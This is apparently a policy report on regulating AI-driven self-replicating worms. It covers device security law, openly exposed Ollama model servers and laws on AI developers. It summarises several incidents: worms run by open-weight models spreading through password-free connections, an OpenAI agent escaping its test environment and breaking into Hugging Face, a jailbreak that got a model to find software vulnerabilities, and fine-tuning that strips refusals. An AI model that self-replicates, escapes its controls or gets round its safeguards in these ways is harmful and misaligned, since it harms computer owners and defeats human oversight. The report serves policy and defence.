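| Importers | Must check that the manufacturer has shown compliance, from 11 December 2027 | May not supply a product without a statement of compliance, since 29 April 2024 |

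The EU reporting duty is the only one of the Act's main duties on manufacturers that already applies. Once a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send a first warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market. If an AI-driven worm began to exploit a flaw in one brand of camera, the authorities should therefore hear about it quickly, provided the manufacturer knew about the attack and obeyed the law.

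An older EU law, the Radio Equipment Directive, also provides some protection. Since 1 August 2025, wireless devices that connect to the internet have had to meet its security requirements, which include not harming the network. These rules cover a new TV box with Wi-Fi, even though most of the Cyber Resilience Act does not yet apply to it.

Importers matter because regulators in the EU and the UK cannot easily reach the many manufacturers based elsewhere. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, an importer must put its own name and address on the product or its packaging and must not sell the product if there is reason to think it fails the requirements. An importer that sells the product under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties. For the most serious breaches, a manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum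 in the UK is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

The worm in Anthropic's experiment used a connection to the emulated devices that had no password. 量子位 mentions the UK's ban on weak default passwords as a measure that could slow a worm, but the ban governs the passwords a device has and, on its wording, does not require every connection to have one. The EU's requirements on unauthorised access and points of entry would cover an open connection of this kind, but not until December 2027.

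### BadBox 2.0 and off-brand TV boxes

Criminals already control household devices on the scale that Anthropic's researchers imagined. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems, and botnets of TV boxes support that view. These botnets also show that much of the market is beyond the reach of product law.

In March 2025 the security company HUMAN described BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than a million cheap Android devices, including TV boxes, tablets and projectors. Google put the number above 10 million when it sued the operators that July. The criminals used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to the owners' internet connections, which let other criminals make their traffic appear to come from ordinary households. Many of the devices were infected before anyone bought them. Others picked up the malicious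 software during setup, when the owner installed apps from an unofficial store.

Rules on updates and passwords are designed for manufacturers that are careless or want to save money. They do little to stop someone in the supply chain from installing malicious software on purpose. Automatic updates normally protect a device, but criminals who control the updates can install whatever they like. The Cyber Resilience Act forbids selling devices compromised in this way, but a regulator has to find someone to hold responsible.

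The companies that make these devices are often difficult to identify. HUMAN traced the devices to factories in mainland China, but sellers offer many of them under model codes such as X96mini, without a brand that a buyer would recognise. If a regulator bans one model, the same box can return under another name, and a fine of 2.5 per cent of turnover has little effect on a company that nobody can identify. Google's lawsuit against the people running the botnet similarly named them only as 25 unidentified parties in China.

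An importer should fill the gap, but there may not be one in the usual sense when a buyer in Leeds or Lyon orders a box from an online marketplace and a seller in another country posts it directly. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, and customs officers can inspect only a tiny share of them. EU law requires wireless products sold this way to have a responsible business within the EU, but some sellers ignore the requirement or give false details. In the UK, the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 allows ministers to impose duties on online marketplaces, which are easier to find than the sellers who use them.

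The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will not apply to boxes already in people's homes, or to any others that reach the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Owners may keep using these boxes for years. If the manufacturer has disappeared, it will not send updates, and most owners cannot tell when criminals are using a box that still plays films.

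Authorities have had some success by acting on the network instead. In December 2024 Germany's federal cybersecurity office found the original BadBox software on up to 30,000 devices in the country. It ordered large internet providers to redirect the devices' traffic, which cut them off from the criminals' servers. The office did not need the manufacturers' cooperation. But this method worked because the devices received commands from central servers, and a worm that carried its own model might not need such servers. The malicious software also stayed on the devices, and BadBox 2.0 appeared within months.

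### How much device rules could do

Device security rules can stop a worm without protecting every device. 量子位 reports that Anthropic's researchers compare the problem to an epidemic, which dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If each infected TV box would infect three others on average, protecting more than two-thirds of the boxes the worm could reach would bring that number below one, and the worm would eventually disappear.

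In practice the threshold could be much higher. People with influenza recover within days, but an infected TV box can keep scanning for new targets until someone cleans or unplugs it. The longer it runs, the more devices it is likely to infect, so a larger share of devices has to be secure. Protected devices also have to be spread through the population. If the insecure ones are concentrated among buyers of the cheapest boxes, a worm could persist in that group even if the average device became much safer.

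Such a worm is expected to spread slowly, which would give defenders time to respond. If it doubled every three days, it would take about nine weeks to grow from a single device to the size of Kimwolf. In that time a manufacturer could issue an update and a national authority could warn the public. Internet providers might also notice the transfer of the model files, which run to several gigabytes. Large uploads would be a better sign than large downloads, because a TV box that streams films downloads that much in an ordinary evening. All of this depends on someone detecting the worm early and on the device having a manufacturer that still supports it.

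The main advantage of device rules is that they do not depend on which model an attacker uses, or on whether the attacker uses AI at all. A camera with no open connections resists both the Kimwolf botnet and an AI-driven worm. Regulators do not have to predict which open-weight model will become dangerous, and publishing another model does not undo a security update. The rules are also useful even if Zhou and Freeman's forecast proves wrong, because ordinary botnets already do considerable harm.

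The UK law excludes most desktop and laptop computers, which were among the targets in the Toronto experiment. The EU Act includes them, but neither law requires owners to install the updates that manufacturers provide or companies to configure their networks properly. Controls on data-centre chips would not cover household devices, which contain ordinary consumer chips.

ABC News quotes Anthropic's advice to make it harder for replicators to spread through systems, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". For device law, that would mean focusing more on the boxes already in use. Regulators could press marketplaces to stop selling device models known to be infected and to contact the people who bought them, since a marketplace has buyers' addresses even when nobody can find the manufacturer. Governments could also help owners replace devices that no longer receive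 updates. Either measure would reach some of the insecure devices that the Cyber Resilience Act's 2027 requirements do not cover.

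## Privately run models exposed on the internet

The Toronto and Anthropic worms needed a way into each machine before they could run a model there. But many people have already set up a model on their own computer and left it open to anyone who finds its address. Most of the known cases involve Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models.

According to Ollama's documentation, the program normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The owner can change one setting to reach it from elsewhere, such as from a phone or a second office. However, Ollama requires no login for requests to a local model. Unless a router or firewall blocks access, a stranger can then list the owner's models and use them, while the owner pays for the electricity.

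### The SentinelOne and Censys scan

In January 2026 two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, published a survey of these open servers. The main report, SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, covers 293 days of scanning, from about March to December 2025. The researchers repeatedly searched the internet for computers that answered as Ollama and recorded the models and capabilities each one listed. They found 175,108 different hosts (computers reachable over the internet) in 130 countries.

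These hosts were not all online at once. The researchers saw 36 per cent of them only once, while a core of about 23,000, or 13 per cent, accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. Home internet addresses change from time to time, so if the researchers told hosts apart by address, they may have counted some home computers more than once.

About 30 per cent of the hosts were in China and just over 20 per cent in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. The Hacker News (2026) lists the rest of the top ten as Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the UK.

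The share of hosts in people's homes is harder to estimate. SentinelOne puts 56 per cent of hosts on the networks of fixed-line telecom companies, which include household internet providers. Under a different classification, home and telecom networks account for 32 per cent, as do the largest cloud companies. In Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate*, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, one of the researchers, says that smaller cloud companies were the largest group, with 32.8 per cent, among hosts that had a model running when the scan reached them. Home users often run models only now and then, whereas rented servers tend to stay on.

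Just over 48 per cent of hosts listed a model capable of calling tools. SentinelOne treats this as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach other systems, and calls it the most severe risk in the survey. But the label describes the model, which can act only through a harness. An attached harness would put the owner's files at risk, and the figure does not measure how many hosts have one.

The most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order by every counting method used. Most hosts had small models, typically with 8 to 14 billion parameters or fewer, and 72 per cent of the versions had been compressed to 4 bits per weight. In Anthropic's tests, newer models of up to 30 billion parameters could not direct a worm through the whole chain. A typical open host would therefore be more useful to a stranger who wants free text and code, such as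 someone writing spam or phishing emails, than to one who wants a base for an autonomous attack.

### What the scan misses

A scan like this finds only computers that accept connections from anyone on the internet. It misses people who run Ollama without exposing it, as its makers intended, and criminals who keep a model on a private machine. SentinelOne and Censys also looked only for Ollama, so their figures exclude other programs that run models.

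Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), published in February by a company that scans for insecure servers, found 12,269 that required no login. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November, according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a search that had given 1,139 results in September 2025 and got more than 25,000 in April 2026, partly because the search engine had become better at recognising Ollama. Comparing surveys that used different methods therefore can't establish a trend. Censys does report growth within its own figures for a broader category. The AI-related infrastructure it found exposed online rose by 63 per cent in nine months, according to Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026).

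### Exposure and misuse

Some open hosts appeared to have a harmful purpose. SentinelOne found at least 201 with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training, and Bernadett-Shapiro mentions 1,385 that owners had set up for writing malicious software and similar work. The latter make up under 1 per cent of all hosts and include what looked like legitimate security research. According to *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters story on LexisNexis, the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm, or just under 2 per cent of all the models they observed.

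These figures describe what owners set up and are little evidence of what strangers do with an open server, but news of the survey soon confused the two. Reuters wrote that criminals could commandeer the computers. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents, says that hackers are exploiting them.

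Later evidence shows that strangers do find these servers, and quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured AI servers. The first malicious request came within five hours, and 11,312 addresses contacted the decoys over four weeks. But only about 6 per cent of those addresses asked a model to generate anything. Most of the traffic consisted of checks on what the server had. (Decoys like these also turn up in other people's scans, as exposed hosts.)

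Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, or 54.8 per cent, by looking for model names that the owners were unlikely to have chosen. On most of these servers, the names were markers apparently left by someone testing whether the server would accept commands. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had presumably not noticed them. Cornelißen points out that the names do not prove that anyone accessed the owners' files, even on the 55 servers where somebody seems to have tried.

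In at least one documented case, an operation hijacked more than 30 AI models and sold access to them, according to a Pillar Security report mentioned by SecurityWeek. Criminals probably use some open servers, but nobody has measured how many.

### Who could close one open server

Suppose a student in Toulouse exposes Ollama on a gaming PC to the internet to use it from the university, then forgets about it. A researcher in Canada finds the PC in a scan and wants someone to close off access. The researcher has the PC's internet address and a list of its models, but not the owner's name.

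| Party | Can it find the student? | What it can do | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | – | Close the server or put a login in front of it | Owns the computer |
| Internet provider | Yes, from its customer records | Pass on a warning or block the connection | Its contract, within EU limits on blocking |
| National cyber agency | Usually only through the provider | Send a warning; in some cases, order the provider to act | National and EU law |
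| Ollama | Only if the student has signed in to an Ollama account | Change later versions of the program | Publishes the official version |
| Model developer | No | Change later models | Publishes its own models |

The student could solve the problem in a few minutes, but only the internet provider can readily identify the student. The provider could forward the researcher's message, and it might also block the connection, which EU net neutrality rules allow where necessary to protect the network or customers' equipment. But it may be reluctant to cut off a paying customer who has broken no law, and it has little reason to hurry while nobody has abused the open server.

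Cyber agencies have stronger powers, but mostly over other kinds of owner. The EU's NIS 2 Directive lets national response teams scan for insecure systems and warn whoever runs them, if the systems belong to organisations it covers, such as hospitals or energy companies. In the United States, the federal agency CISA can subpoena a provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable system related to critical infrastructure, but the law expressly excludes home computers. Germany's order to internet providers in the BadBox case concerned devices with malicious software on them, and the student's PC has none. The police would need to suspect a crime.

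Neither the software's maker nor the model's developer can close the server. Ollama says it does not see the prompts people send to local models. The developer knows even less, since the student may have downloaded the model from somewhere else. When Reuters asked Meta how people might report concerns about misuse of its open models, Meta declined to answer and pointed to its safety tools and guide to responsible use. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that developers are not responsible for every misuse but still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and provide tools and guidance.

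The exception to Ollama's lack of control is the larger models it runs on its own cloud service. Rapid7 found at least one of these listed on 79 per cent of the open servers. If a server's owner has signed in, strangers may be able to use the cloud models through the owner's account. Those requests pass through Ollama's systems, so Ollama could suspend the account as an ordinary vendor would. Rapid7 does not know how many owners had signed in, because it sent no requests to the models.

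The case would be simpler if the student had rented a server, because a cloud company knows its customers and can switch off a machine under its terms of service. LeakIX counted 12,269 open servers, and four companies (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo) hosted 4,097 of them, or a third. If all four warned their customers, the warnings would cover that third without any new law. A business also has more duties than a student. If a stranger reaches personal data through a business's server, EU data protection law normally requires the business to notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering the breach.

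### What a few suppliers could change

SentinelOne calls the combination of scattered operators and concentrated suppliers "governance inversion". Thousands of people in 130 countries decide how to run their servers, but they mostly choose from the same few models. Bernadett-Shapiro notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 reached fourth place within days of its release, and concludes that whoever makes good models easy to install will shape how people use them.

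Bernadett-Shapiro's claim that just two companies provide the models is too strong, because Google's Gemma2 came third in the survey's own ranking. The family names also seem to follow the technical design recorded in each model's file. Ollama lists a well-known model from the French company Mistral as a Llama design, so the Llama total probably includes models that Meta did not make.

The concentration in software looks greater. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched for 15 programs in April 2025 and found 320,102 exposed services, of which 155,423 were Ollama. Many of the others were chat windows or programming tools. Ollama made up 90 per cent of the exposed services from the seven programs they class as running or serving models. The search would have missed programs that companies keep behind firewalls, so Ollama's share of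 all use is probably lower.

A change to Ollama could therefore affect most known open servers. Its most important default is already safe, since a new installation is closed to outsiders. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is public by default, which contradicts the company's documentation, but an owner can easily open it by accident. Many people install Ollama inside Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Cornelißen explains that the example command in Ollama's Docker instructions lets other computers connect to the server, and that a common Linux firewall does not block those connections. Ollama could correct the example with almost no effort.

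The bigger dispute is over whether Ollama should have a built-in login to protect servers that are open to the internet. Users have asked for one since October 2023, and some have written the code for it. The maintainers have repeatedly turned them down, arguing that operators need many different kinds of login, so it is better to keep Ollama simple and let people put a separate program in front of it to check passwords. LeakIX calls this negligence and says that nobody follows the advice. It counted thousands of servers whose owners had not, but its count leaves out servers whose owners had, so it cannot establish that nobody does.

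Older software offers some precedent. The makers of the database programs Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch once left users to add their own protection, but all three changed this approach after attackers found large numbers of open servers. In January 2017 alone, criminals wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. Since 2016, Redis has refused outside connections unless the owner deliberately allows them.

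If Ollama did the same, the student in Toulouse would have to choose a password before using the PC from the university. The program could also display a warning, which would reach the student without anyone having to identify them. Existing servers would be protected only after an update, which would break some owners' working set-ups. On Macs and Windows computers, Ollama downloads updates automatically and asks the owner to restart it, but on Linux, which most servers use, the owner has to install them manually. About 1,000 of the 12,269 servers LeakIX found still had a serious flaw that Ollama had fixed in 2024. That suggests a new default would reach most open servers within a couple of years and miss perhaps one in twelve.

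Other software can also undo a safe default. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes an Nvidia product that exposed Ollama's interface without a login on some Windows computers. Ollama's code is public, so anyone can remove a restriction, though few ordinary users would bother. A login would protect owners from strangers, but it would not stop a criminal from misusing a model on their own machine, because they don't need an open server.

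Model developers can change what their next model refuses, but many operators keep the old one. Qwen2 and Gemma2 were still among the three leading families in a survey that ran for months after their successors came out. Bernadett-Shapiro argues against restricting American open models because operators would switch to Qwen. A developer's defaults are influential as long as most people are content to keep them, and people are more likely to keep a login requirement than a refusal that gets in the way of their work.

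### Reasons for running a model locally

Any rule for these servers would also affect people who run models at home or at work for ordinary reasons. Sokhansanj describes an offline chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure, and notes that a local model works without an internet connection, such as on a plane or in a remote area. People who already own a suitable computer avoid paying for each request. They can also retrain the model for a specialised task. An American company can run a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's locally without sending its data to China.

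Local models also matter to people who have reason to fear surveillance or censorship, because a government can demand a vendor's records or tell the vendor what to censor. Sokhansanj adds that vendors' refusals are often too broad and block legitimate work in education or political organising. Requiring everyone to register a local model, or to send its prompts to a monitoring service, would take away much of what these users value.

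A rule about open servers need not reduce the privacy of people who run their own models. Owners can keep strangers out and still reach their models from elsewhere through a login or a private network. Leaving a server open puts the owner's privacy at risk. Rapid7 found that 28 per cent of the open servers had a type of model that people often use to search documents, and suspects that many of these were connected to internal files. Requiring software makers to include a login, or cloud companies to warn customers about open servers, would protect the confidentiality that leads many people to choose a local model.

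## EU and US laws addressed to model developers

A login for Ollama or a security rule for cameras works regardless of which model an attacker uses. The EU, California and New York have also passed laws about AI models themselves, which place duties on the developers. These laws identify the most dangerous models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. None of them generally forbids developers from publishing a model's weights.

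### The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Whoever develops such a model and supplies it in the EU is its provider, even if the model is free. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

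A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks. They must also test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds details, such as a written safety framework and a two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must still show that they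 comply with the Act.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing the technical documentation, informing other companies and appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data, and they are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties. To qualify as open source, a model must have published weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Meta's Llama licences require very large companies to ask for separate permission, so Llama models probably do not count as open source under the guidelines.

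Developers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Toronto worm's model came out in 2025, so its developer may not have to meet any of these duties yet.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The Californian law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

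The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes an AI-driven worm. However, the definition applies only to models above the compute threshold.

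Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so much of the law's effect comes from holding companies to their promises. In an early dispute of this kind, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026).

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold must also publish a report on it. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only those it discovers. The developer of an open-weight model would usually have to learn of an incident from a victim or the news.

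New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that prohibition and closely follows California's law. One difference is that New York's financial regulator has broad powers to write further rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

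| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
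| Safety framework | Systemic-risk models, under the code of practice | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay", for systemic-risk models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Open-source models | Exempt from some basic duties | No exemption | No exemption |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, and more for repeat violations according to the governor's office |

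Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress or a court could override one.

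### A 27-billion-parameter model and the thresholds

The standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the weights.

Suppose a model has 27 billion parameters, the same number as the Qwen model that copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts. Suppose also that its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its earlier Qwen3 models. The estimate is then:

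6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 58 per cent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 6 per cent of the American one. Trained on the same amount of data, a model would need about 46 billion parameters to cross the EU threshold and about 460 billion to cross the American one. The estimate is only illustrative, because it leaves out any training after the main run.

Some much larger models may also fall below the EU threshold. GLM-5.2, the model that directed the worm in Anthropic's test, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Its developer, Z.ai, reported that GLM-5, an earlier version of the same size, uses 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.2 has had more training, so its total is higher and could be above or below the threshold.

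The developer of the 27-billion-parameter model would have the EU's basic duties, because its training used far more than 10^23 FLOP. If the licence was open source, only the copyright policy and the summary of training data would still be required, and neither addresses worms. California and New York would require nothing for this model, even if the developer's revenue was well above $500 million.

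The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It can consider the model's test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. But the model's capabilities or impact must be comparable to those of the most advanced models, and a model that can run a worm may fall far short of that. If the Commission designated such a model, it could eventually order the provider to withdraw it from the market, but this would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

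California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. However, its task is to keep them focused on the most advanced models and best-resourced developers, so this review may not extend the law to small models.

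### Fine-tuning and harnesses

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the modified version under EU law. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 27-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training it on 12 trillion more tokens. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

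Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than that. Someone who retrained this model on 10 million tokens to make it comply with harmful requests would use about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the amount that would make them its provider. The threshold measures how much training someone has done, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous they have made the model. A lower threshold would cover many ordinary businesses that adapt models to their own documents, and most people who remove refusals would probably ignore it.

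SB 53 is also unlikely to cover them. It counts the original training compute when deciding whether a model is above the threshold, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, that much compute themselves.

Writing a harness or running the model adds no training compute, so someone who writes a harness does not become the model's provider, no matter how much the harness improves the results. For example, the notes that made a small model more successful in Anthropic's test would not have counted as training compute under the law.

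The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which consist of a model and the software around it, so the author of a harness could be the provider of a system. But the demanding duties apply to specified high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed them until at least December 2027. Open-source systems are mostly exempt unless they have a high-risk or prohibited use or fall under the Act's transparency rules. The author of a free, general-purpose agent program would therefore have few duties, if any.

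### Who would answer for a worm

Suppose a criminal downloads a version of the 27-billion-parameter model from which a volunteer has removed the refusals. The criminal adapts a public agent program to turn the model into a worm and releases it. The worm takes over a home gaming PC and a hospital server.

| Party | Duties under the three AI laws | Other laws that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Basic EU duties; none in California or New York | Claims for negligence or public nuisance, both largely untested |
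| Volunteer who removed the refusals | None | Computer crime law, if they meant to help with a crime |
| Author of the agent program | Few or none | Computer crime law, if they meant to help with a crime |
| Owner of the gaming PC | None | None in most cases; the owner is a victim |
| Hospital | None for the worm | EU cybersecurity and data protection law |
| Attacker | None that would stop the attack | Laws against hacking and malicious software |

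The attacker is the easiest person to convict, but may be harder to find than anyone else involved. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, deliberately damaging computers by sending them a malicious program can carry up to ten years in prison for a first offence. An EU directive requires member states to set a maximum sentence of at least three years for using a purpose-built tool to attack a large number of computers. Using AI makes little difference to the attacker's liability, because the attacker still chose to release the worm.

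Someone who loses control of a worm can still be convicted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. He was convicted under the same US statute, and the appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. American police could arrest Morris because he was in the United States, but they have much less chance of arresting a member of a state-sponsored group in China, such as the one that used Claude Code in 2025.

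Under EU law, the author of an agent program commits a crime by producing or distributing it if the program is designed mainly for hacking and the author intends someone to use it for that. The intent requirement allows security research like the Toronto team's. People who publish an ordinary agent program also do nothing illegal when a criminal adapts it. Victims in the United States cannot sue these publishers for negligent design under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which excludes such claims.

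A victim could still try to sue the model's developer for ordinary negligence. They would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack and that releasing the model caused the damage. Causation would be hard to prove if the attacker could have downloaded another model that was just as good. New EU rules on defective products, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require proof of fault, but they exempt open-source software supplied outside a business, and only individuals can claim. The PC's owner might have a better case against the manufacturer of an insecure router than against the model's developer.

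In the EU, the authorities would probably learn of the worm from the hospital, which must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The model's developer would have no duty to report anything, because the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

### California's suit against OpenAI

When one company controls all the parts of an AI system, a government can sue that company. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the model repository. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the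 Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the whole community. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The court has not yet ruled.

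Public nuisance law is much older than AI regulation, has no compute threshold, and may have suited this case better than SB 53. SB 53 would treat the attack as a critical safety incident only if it led to deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, or if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The two sides could argue for a long time about the second condition, and California could then win at most $1 million per violation.

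OpenAI had trained the model and was running the test, so a judge can order it to test its models more safely. The developer in the worm example could change only how it trains and releases its next model.

Nuisance law does not always require the defendant to be in control when the harm occurs. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint in houses built before 1951. The companies no longer controlled the paint, but they or their predecessors had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. A state could try a similar argument against a developer that promoted an open-weight model despite evidence that it could run a worm. The state would have to prove what the developer knew, and the lead-paint case did not involve criminals who turned the product into a weapon.

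### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government did not publish its order suspending foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's two statements are the main first-hand evidence of what the order required. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X that the government had relaxed the controls after two weeks of work with Anthropic.

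Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the directive's legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had often sent such letters to companies selling chip equipment to China. But a ban on every foreign national, including those in the United States, had no precedent.

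The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government could therefore use the order to obtain a better safeguard as well as a suspension.

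Anthropic also tried the same tasks on other models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was no worse than its competitors. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so if the result is right, the order removed a closed model from the market while people could still download one that could do the same tasks.

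The government could not have used the same legal route against published weights, because US export rules generally exclude software that is already public. It could still order an American developer not to publish a future model, or ask for a delay. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so it was already seeking influence over releases although no law required its approval.

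Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A private letter is quick, but it does not make clear to other developers what they have to do. According to Just Security, the department may have few alternatives unless the government is willing to adopt wider safety rules.

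### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, along with those that make child sexual abuse material. Like the Act's other bans, it covers supplying a system and using one. The ban has no compute threshold, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply. A small company that builds a nudification app on someone else's open-weight image model is therefore responsible for the app, even though it did not train the model. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

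The ban can succeed against apps without controlling the underlying model because apps have to attract customers. An app usually needs a name, a website and a way to take payment, which gives regulators several businesses to contact. The ban is much weaker against someone who makes the images at home with a downloaded model. The Act does not regulate private, non-professional use of AI, so those cases depend on national criminal law.

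A similar ban on AI worms would add very little. Releasing a worm is already a crime, and its author does not advertise it to the public. The approach might work better against businesses that sell AI hacking tools, since they also have to find buyers.

### The case for regulating developers

Developers are a sensible place to start regulating, even though they cannot control everything that happens to their models. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and a regulator with a small staff can supervise ten developers much more easily than millions of users. The developer also knows the most about how the model was made and has the staff to test it. It decides whether to publish the weights, and nobody can recall them once they are published.

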